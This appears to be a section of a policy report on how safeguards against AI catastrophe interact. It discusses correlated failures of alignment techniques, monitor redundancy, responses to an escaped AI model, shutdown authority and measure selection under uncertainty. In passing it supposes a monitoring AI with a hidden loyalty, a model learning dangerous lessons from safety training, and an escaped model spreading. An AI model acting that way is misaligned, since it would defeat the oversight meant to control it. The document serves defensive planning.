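A mediocre safeguard can reduce risk more than a good one if the good one shares a weakness with the safeguards already in place and the mediocre one does not. Dung and Mai (2025) make this point about alignment techniques in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*.

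Dung and Mai examined seven techniques and seven conditions under which they might fail. Three techniques that need few resources to use with today's models, including training on human ratings, might all fail under the same five conditions. Two others, debate between AI systems in front of a human judge and direct changes to a model's internal representations, complement each other well. Both might fail under only one of the conditions, in which a model draws dangerous lessons from its safety training. These are theoretical judgements, and Dung and Mai knew of no highly capable model trained through debate.

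Several events could disable many of the candidate conditions at once:

- A war could close the crisis channel between governments, end inspections, hurry untested AI into use and consume the fuel and medicine stored for another emergency.
- A captured government would control the incident reports, the licences and the emergency powers.
- If one AI model writes the patches, monitors other AI agents and advises emergency officials, a single flaw or hidden loyalty could affect all three jobs.
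- An unforeseen jump in capability could make safety tests, security standards and repair schedules inadequate in the same week. It would also defeat at least four of Dung and Mai's seven techniques.

The shared cause can seem unrelated to the disaster that follows. In 1977 a bomb at Gran Canaria's airport diverted planes to Tenerife, where parked aircraft blocked the usual taxi route. Two jumbo jets had to taxi on the runway and collided in fog, killing 583 people. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the accident to show how one emergency can remove the safeguards against another.

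One remedy is to make safeguards differ from one another. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for keeping AI agents within the law, spreads them across different mechanisms, AI models and organizations. Sakharov warns that this may not be enough, because different monitors at an accelerator can depend on the same equipment for removing the beam. Similarly, a company might have models from two developers watch its AI agents but send both alarms to one manager, who may be asleep. A test should therefore run from the first alarm to the final action and check that the action comes in time.

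### What each measure needs from the others

Layered safeguards give several chances to stop a threat, but many measures work only if several steps all succeed. Suppose stopping an escaped model requires its developer to report the escape promptly, officials to understand the report, and cloud companies to shut down the right servers. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, the response works only 51% of the time. A planner who mistook the steps for three layers, any one of which could stop the model, would expect the response to work 99.2% of the time.

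| Measure | What it needs | What happens otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A limit on AI training | Verification | Each state suspects the others and keeps racing |
| Incident reporting | Secure storage | Thieves learn which safeguards are weak |
| Early access for defenders | Delayed general release | Attackers get the tool before the repairs are done |
| Emergency response | Warning | Officials act after the model has spread |
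| Authority limits | Information security | An intruder removes the limit |
| Emergency shutdown | Food, water and medicine | Leaders hesitate, or the shutdown kills more people |

The last row is Gruetzemacher's argument for stockpiling.

Planners should look for the weakest step before improving a strong one. If officials understood only 20% of the reports in the example, the response would work 13% of the time, and perfect reporting would raise that only to 16%. One organization may also be unable to act until another does. For example, a cloud company can't search for copies of an escaped model until the developer explains how to recognize them. Mengesha suggests having organizations work through scenarios together to find such cases. They could do this before any law requires it.

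### Measures that get in each other's way

Some safeguards obstruct others even when both work as intended. Secrecy meant to stop thieves can also keep out independent reviewers, and delaying the release of open weights gives scientists less to study. Shutting down a network to contain an escaped AI could cut off engineers repairing other machines.

Careful design can sometimes ease a conflict between safeguards. Suppose a country wants to be able to shut down its data centres quickly without letting any one person order a shutdown. It gives keys to three officials, each of whom has a 90% chance of being reachable within an hour. If all three must agree, the government can act within the hour 73% of the time. If any two can authorise a shutdown, it can act 97% of the time, and a single corrupt official still can't order one. The officials should work for different institutions, so that a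 president can't dismiss two of them.

A single measure can also hinder one safeguard while helping another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that travel restrictions during a pandemic could slow research on a treatment while accidentally making a terrorist attack harder. They didn't include such interactions in their calculations, so their advice to spread money across the layers is a starting point for planning.

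### Few studies test combinations

Very little research tests how safeguards against AI catastrophe work together. The survey on private models and DNA screening covers only the biological pathway, and Saeri and colleagues didn't specify the measures in their broader package.

The most systematic search for good combinations deals with milder harms. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) studied political manipulation, unemployment and sensational news caused by AI in the media. Members of the public had suggested 31 measures against political manipulation, which can be combined in more than two billion ways. The researchers searched for effective sets with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters the best sets found so far. An AI model rewrote short stories about each harm as if a set of measures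 were in force, and an AI then rated how much less severe the harm seemed.

The best set of measures depended heavily on how the researchers weighted their goals. With equal weight on reducing harm, keeping costs low and following public preferences, the set usually contained one or two measures. With half the weight on reducing harm, it contained about five. When only harm counted, it contained 11 on average, including some that experts considered unworkable. Barnett and colleagues measured perceived harm, so the results can't show that any set would work in practice.

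*From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) draws on a simulation of students. In the simulation, redesigning the curriculum made other measures more effective, but some combinations made degrees take longer without reducing dropout. The findings don't transfer to AI catastrophe, but they are a good reason to test combinations of safeguards before adopting them.

*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises that are the nearest thing to a rehearsal. The 119 participants, who included senior government officials, faced a pandemic from an accidentally released, AI-generated virus while states and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons. Such exercises can reveal confusion about who should act. To learn how much a safeguard such as early warning adds, organizers could run the same scenario with two teams and give only one of them the warning.

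### A method for choosing

Waiting for better evidence has its own dangers. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma": acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting can leave society exposed. A government can reduce both problems by choosing in this order:

1. Start with measures that help on several pathways and worsen none under most reasonable assumptions.
2. Attach checks to measures with mixed effects before they begin.
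3. Where a measure might do harm, prefer a version that the government can undo.
4. Set dates and events that will force a review.

The first step resembles Robust Decision Making, which Mengesha recommends. Planners test a strategy against hundreds of plausible futures to find those in which it fails, so they don't have to agree on one forecast. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want the United States to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep its long-term options open.

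In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest events that could force a review, such as AI completing, without help, software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. They would judge security measures by what AI can do, and adjust policy for workers when effects on jobs appear.

This method favours mild measures, which could be a mistake if the danger is severe. In the earlier invented table, a single national project lowered total risk for someone who thought loss of control was 20% likely, even though it made a power grab more likely. Governments should therefore work out the checks for stronger measures now, even if they don't expect to use them soon.

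### Three measures for one year

If a government can fund three measures this year, a sensible first choice is repairing software and practising manual operation at hospitals and utilities. This starts helping within months and is useful whoever or whatever causes a failure. The other two choices depend on the government's beliefs.

A slow project is less valuable if the catastrophe is likely to come before it is finished. Suppose a vaccine factory would halve the damage from an engineered pandemic but take three years to build, while masks and air cleaners would cut the damage by a quarter and be ready in three months. The factory's average reduction is only 20% if there is a 60% chance that the pandemic comes before it opens, and 40% if that chance is 20%. The factory is the better choice if the chance is below half, assuming the masks and air cleaners are ready in time. Sarma and colleagues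 note that some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expect artificial general intelligence within one to four years, which would be too soon for many long projects.

Trust matters most for emergency powers. Suppose a power to shut down data centres and networks cuts the risk of losing control of AI by 0.4 percentage points, but adds three points to the risk of a power grab if the people in office are willing to abuse it. The power then lowers risk only if the chance of having such people in office is below about 13%. If automatic expiry after three days cut the added risk to one point, the limit would rise to 40%. (These figures are invented too, and treat the two risks as simply adding up.)

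| | The government trusts its checks | It or a successor might abuse its powers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Danger likely within two years | Repairs and drills; an incident office; shutdown powers that expire | Repairs and drills; an incident office that also reports to the legislature; masks and air cleaners |
| Danger likely later | Repairs and drills; a vaccine factory; research on verification | Repairs and drills; a vaccine factory; AI tools for courts and the legislature |

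The incident office appears only in the top row because a government that expects more time can set it up next year. A government unsure about timing could fund two quick measures and one slow one.

Governments are poor judges of their own trustworthiness, and the least trustworthy may be the most confident. Ministers can instead ask whether they would want their strongest opponents to hold the same powers, since those opponents may win the next election. They can also look at past behaviour, such as whether earlier emergency powers ended on time.

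Review events can then change the government's choice. If AI starts completing projects that take weeks, the government should move to the top row. If ministers ignore a court ruling, the government should move to the right-hand column. Those ministers are unlikely to make that change themselves, so the legislature should be able to withdraw the money for shutdown powers without their consent.
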